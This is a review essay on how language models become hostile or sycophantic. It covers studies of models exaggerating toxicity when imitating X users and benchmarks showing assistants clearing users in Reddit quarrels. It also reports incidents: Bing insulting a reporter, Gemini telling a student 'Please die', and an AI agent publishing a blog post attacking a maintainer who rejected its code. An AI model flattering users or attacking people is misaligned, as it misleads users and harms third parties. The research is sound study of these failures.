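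Personal examples can also make a model more hostile than the person it imitates. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek imitate 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. Each model answered the same tweets as the real user under two types of prompt. One gave only an estimate of the user's political leaning, and the other gave the user's name, biography and 30 of their tweets.

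About 5% of the real users' replies scored above 0.6 on Google's Perspective tool, the researchers' threshold for toxicity. When the prompt gave only a user's political leaning, all the models wrote few toxic replies. Including the user's own tweets weakened the models' usual restraint, so toxicity rose, and both Google models exceeded the human rate.

The researchers also ranked each generated reply by toxicity among the 30 tweets in its prompt. If a model imitates the tweets faithfully, its replies should be spread evenly around the middle rank. Replies from nearly all the models tended to rank above the middle, especially those from larger models, and many of the Google models' replies were more toxic than all 30 tweets.

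These ranks show that the models lean towards the harsher end of the text they were given, but ranks can make small differences look large. If most of a user's tweets score 0.03, a reply that scores 0.10 will rank near the top and still be harmless. A fair comparison would also rank the real replies, because people may be ruder when answering a political opponent than in the rest of their tweets. The excess over the human rate of 5% is the stronger evidence of exaggeration because it doesn't depend on this ranking, though it applies only to the Google models.

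The models also exaggerated partisanship. When DeepSeek imitated Republicans, its replies matched their politics about 45% of the time when it was given only their political leaning and 95% when it was given their tweets. For users the researchers classed as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. A more partisan reply might well attack the other party or its candidate, which would direct the added hostility at groups and third parties rather than at the person being answered.

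The hashtags are weak evidence against that. Supportive hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 were up to 10 to 15 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in the users' own, while #kamalaistheproblem and #oldmantrump, which attack a candidate, were slightly less common than in the users' replies. DeepSeek may have exaggerated loyalty more than hostility towards opponents, at least in hashtags. But hashtags are a minor part of how people insult each other, and 96% of the human tweets had none.

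Nudo and colleagues didn't label targets either, but their design is the best one here for doing so. Each generated reply is paired with a human reply to the same tweet, which removes both the selection problem and the difference in thread position that complicate ToxiChat. Labelling the toxic replies on both sides would show whether the Google models added attacks on the tweet's author, on a politician or on a party's supporters. The main difficulty would be finding enough toxic replies. At a rate of 5%, it takes 10,000 human replies to find 500 toxic ones, and the prompts that give only a political leaning would produce even fewer.

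## Whether chat assistants blame the user or someone else

A model imitating a user of X can attack a tweet's author, a politician or a whole political party. When someone asks a chat assistant who was wrong in a quarrel, it has fewer people to blame, mainly the person asking, who will read the answer, and the other person, who usually won't.

The Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole has many posts in which people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. Readers can give one of four verdicts: "You're the Asshole", "Not the Asshole", "Everyone Sucks Here" or "No Assholes Here" (Ayad and Mitra, 2026, *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*). Several teams have given these posts to assistants and compared their verdicts with the readers'.

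### Posters whom readers had blamed

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, gave eight models 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster. The models cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65%. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

A larger study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts of this kind. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

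This percentage is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, so any disagreement with the readers counts as leniency. A program that tossed a coin would clear about 50% of the posters without favouring anybody. To show a bias towards the user, researchers need a test that can distinguish favouritism from random verdicts.

### The same quarrel told from the other side

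The latest version of the benchmark, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), includes such a test. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which readers had decided the poster was not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the point of view of the person in the wrong. The 11 models then judged the two versions separately and could answer only "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole".

On average, the chat assistants cleared both narrators of blame in 48% of the pairs, whereas random verdicts would clear both in 25%. The rate varied widely by model: 15% each for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

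In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test in spring 2026 with newer models and 1,000 of the pairs. They compared each company's chat app with its programming interface (API), which developers use to connect a model to their own software. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators.

| Model | Through the API | In the chat app |
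|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models cleared both sides much more often in the app than through the API, and DeepSeek did the reverse. Apps may add hidden instructions, safety systems and other features, but the study can't show which of these caused the differences. Most published tests use the API, so their results may not reflect what ordinary users see.

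The test also has weaknesses. It offers only two of the forum's four verdicts, so a model that would otherwise have answered "No Assholes Here" has to clear both narrators, even though that judgment is consistent and isn't flattery. When GPT-4o retold the stories, it may have made some wrongdoers more sympathetic than they were or left out the worst of what they did. Cheng and colleagues also assume that people would endorse only one side of each conflict, but different people who each heard only one side might well clear whichever narrator they heard.

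Models that reason before they answer may show less of this two-sided approval. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) audited the benchmark and found less of it in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.

### Where the blame goes

A chat assistant can clear the user without blaming anyone else, but some answers clearly shift the blame. GPT-4o's reply about the rubbish also called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins. Klem and Peters quote DeepSeek's reply to a poster who disliked how close their best friend was to their ex-boyfriend. The reply appealed to an unspoken code among friends and added that "your friend is currently breaking it", which is a mild attack on a third party.

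No one seems to have counted how often chat assistants blame the user or someone else. In an exploratory analysis in the 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, replies that took the user's side were significantly less likely to mention or consider the other person's perspective. This suggests neglect of the absent person more than hostility.

Assistants also often avoid giving a verdict unless the prompt requires one. Ayad and Mitra had GPT 4.1 Mini write 690 everyday quarrels, modelled on posts that had divided the forum, and then gave them to four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated who was wrong in about 65% of its answers. The other three more often offered perspectives and suggestions without an explicit judgement. According to Stanford (2026), assistants rarely told users that they were "right" but tended to excuse them in neutral, academic-sounding language. One user had spent two years pretending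 to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The assistant called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

### Face

Cheng and colleagues explain such answers with Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image a person wants others to accept. Later writers divided face into positive face, the wish to be approved of, and negative face, the wish to be free from imposition. Telling someone "you were selfish" threatens positive face, and "you must apologise tonight" threatens negative face. The researchers call it social sycophancy when a model protects the user's face too much.

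Besides the two-sided test, the study measures whether a reply comforts the user (validation), hedges instead of giving clear guidance (indirectness), or accepts the user's description of the situation without question (framing). On posts where readers had blamed the poster, the 11 models did these things more often on average than the top human comments, by 50 percentage points for validation, 57 for indirectness and 34 for framing. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, comforting posters about as rarely as people did and questioning their framing more often than people did.

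GPT-4o labelled the replies, and how well its labels match human ones is disputed. In *ELEPHANT*, they agreed with the majority of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time, after those annotators had discussed their disagreements in a pilot round. Klem and Peters found a much weaker match. Among the replies on which their two annotators agreed, the annotators found indirectness in 20% and GPT-4o in 39%. For framing, the figures were 30% and 52%. The rates of indirectness and framing based on GPT-4o's labels may therefore be considerably too high. For validation, the figures were closer, at 63% and 70%, but the labels still often differed on individual replies. The two-sided test avoids this problem because it doesn't need a judge.

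A reply can also comfort the user while blaming them. "I understand why you were angry, but you owe her an apology" counts as validation. A high validation rate therefore shows that an assistant is gentle with users, but not whom it blames.

### Training on user ratings

Developers commonly train assistants on comparisons in which people choose the better of two replies. If people prefer replies that spare their feelings, this training will reward assistants for not blaming the user, even though nobody asked for that.

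There is good evidence that people like replies that take their side. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either took their side or didn't. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the approving replies about 9 to 15% higher and were more willing to use the approving assistant again. Approval also made them more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they don't show how much people would prefer flattery to a balanced answer.

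The preference also appears slightly in training data. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues examined pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets. Validation appeared in 38% of preferred replies and 33% of rejected ones, and indirectness appeared in 58% and 54%, respectively. There was no significant difference in framing.

Under the formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a faint preference can have a large effect. Suppose that 30% of a model's replies comfort the user before training, and that comforting replies earn a reward 0.2 higher than the rest. If β, which controls how closely the model is held to its earlier behaviour, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a comforting reply by *e*², or about 7.4, and the share of comforting replies rises to 76%. These numbers are invented, and real training may not have this effect.

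Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this directly with three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. The table shows how often each copy comforted posters whom the forum had blamed. Human commenters did so in 6.7% of cases. The table leaves out incoherent replies, which were very common before fine-tuning.

| Stage | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
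|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.4% | 19.6% | 18.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 62.0% | 73.9% | 58.9% |
| After preference training | 52.1% | 87.5% | 51.1% |
| Final version | 52.7% | 82.5% | 52.7% |

Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then made OLMo more comforting and the other two models less comforting. Across three benchmarks and three models, preference training raised the overall score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

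Preference training had a clearer effect on indirectness. For the same posts, it raised the rate of indirect responses from 65% to 84% in OLMo and from 70% to 83% in Tülu, but lowered the rate slightly in SmolLM3. Preference training may therefore increase indirectness more than warmth.

The result also doesn't fully rule out user ratings as a cause. Much of the fine-tuning data was written by other models that had already gone through preference training. If the people who rated those older models liked flattery, that preference could have reached the new models through the data. All three models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the developers of the largest assistants haven't released the versions needed to run the same test.

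Part of the tendency to agree with the user is present before any post-training. When a prompt described a user's opinions and then asked for the model's own, base models agreed with the user about 71 or 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. This fits the 2021 finding that DialoGPT and the original GPT-3, which had no post-training, readily agreed with the comments they were answering.

The yes-or-no verdicts add little evidence about the cause. The base models gave nearly the same answer to every post. Even the final version of Tülu cleared 99.4% of the posters whom readers had blamed, and it cleared both narrators in 99.7% of pairs. This looks more like a tendency to give the same answer than like tact.

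### Public judgement and private advice

Reddit users judge a stranger in front of a crowd, whereas an assistant answers one person who has just asked it for help, usually in private. Given the evidence for audience design, people would probably speak differently in these two settings, so the setting may explain some of the gap between assistants and Reddit.

In a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng raised a related doubt about using highly rated online comments as the human standard. Readers select these comments by voting, and a blunt verdict may well attract more votes than a careful one. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect an assistant to play, such as adviser, editor or neutral outsider. Users often expect several of these at once, so any single baseline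 is imperfect. Cheng and colleagues had also checked their results against the judgements of paid online workers. But this check didn't change the setting, because the workers weren't talking to the person they judged.

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) provides the closest human baseline. In its scenes, one character gives another feedback on a performance, such as playing the piano, and wants to be informative, kind, or both. People soften their criticism in these scenes too. When they want to be both informative and kind about a terrible performance, they tend to choose "wasn't terrible" over "was bad".

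The larger models did much the same, but they sometimes kept softening when the goal was only to inform, where people often said "was bad". Zhao and Hawkins then had 156 people and three models write their own feedback. Other people preferred the models' version in 66% of comparisons, and the preference was strongest when the goal was to inform. Human tact therefore explains some of the softness, and models appear to be somewhat softer than people. But a bad piano recital is not a moral offence, and the participants were imagining the conversation, so we can't tell from this study how often a friend would tell someone that he was right to deceive his girlfriend.

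No study appears to have collected human verdicts on these quarrels in private conversation. Researchers could pair volunteers in a one-to-one chat, have one tell a forum story as their own and ask the other for advice, then have different listeners hear the opposite side. If listeners cleared both narrators in 40% of quarrels, most of the assistants in these studies would seem to behave roughly as people do. A rate of 5% would suggest that the private setting explains little of the assistants' tendency to clear both sides.

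*ELEPHANT* keeps the model the same but rewrites the posts in the third person, so that the user is no longer the person being judged. On posts whose writers had been blamed by readers, GPT-4o's validation rate exceeded the human rate by 76 percentage points in the first person and 32 in the third. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gap fell from 51 points to 34. The verdicts changed little. GPT-4o cleared both sides in 40% of pairs told in the first person and 35% of pairs told in the third, while Llama did so in 67% and 68%.

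This is the best available evidence on whether assistants spare the user in particular. Much of the comfort seems to depend on the user being the person in trouble, but most of the tendency to clear both sides of a conflict does not. Protecting the user's face therefore can't be the main cause of that tendency, at least in these two models. A simpler explanation is that each version of the story still leaves out what its narrator would leave out, and the model accepts the account it receives. A model could side with the user for that reason alone, because users tell their own stories.

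Any larger version of this experiment should separate verdict from tone, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) does. It compares answers to a first-person post with answers to the same events retold about "Person A", and counts two answers as the same verdict if they assign fault for the act in the same way, even if one opens with more sympathy.

### Systems that turned on the people they dealt with

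AI systems have also attacked people they were dealing with, sometimes viciously, as three well-known incidents show. We can't tell from these incidents how often this happens, because shocking conversations are much more likely to reach the news than the millions of dull ones.

In February 2023, Microsoft let testers try a new chatbot in its Bing search engine. The Associated Press reported that, in a long conversation with one of its reporters, the chatbot denied its past mistakes, grew hostile when asked to explain itself, and compared the reporter to Hitler. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the system, and soon limited users to five questions per session. A long argument gives a model more and more hostile text to continue, including its own. Tests with one post and one reply would miss that kind of escalation.

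The Gemini case in November 2024 is harder to explain. CBS News reported that a graduate student in Michigan was asking Google's assistant about the difficulties of ageing adults when it told him that he was a burden on society and ended with "Please die." Google called the reply nonsensical, said that it broke the company's rules and promised to prevent similar ones. The message insulted only the student, who had apparently done nothing to provoke it. Assistants usually spare users and commonly refuse to write hate against groups, but neither tendency prevented this reply.

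In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked someone other than its user. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib, had rejected the agent's code. The agent then published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice against AI contributors and speculated about his insecurities. Shambaugh has published a first-hand account of the incident. The agent's anonymous owner later denied having told it to write the attack, which outsiders can't easily check.

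Shambaugh had dealt with the agent directly, but he was a third party in the post, which was about him and addressed to the public. The agent was also working for somebody else. An agent that attacks an outsider who blocked its task favours the side it is working for, as does an assistant that excuses its user by blaming an absent friend. Bing and Gemini instead attacked the person they were supposed to help.
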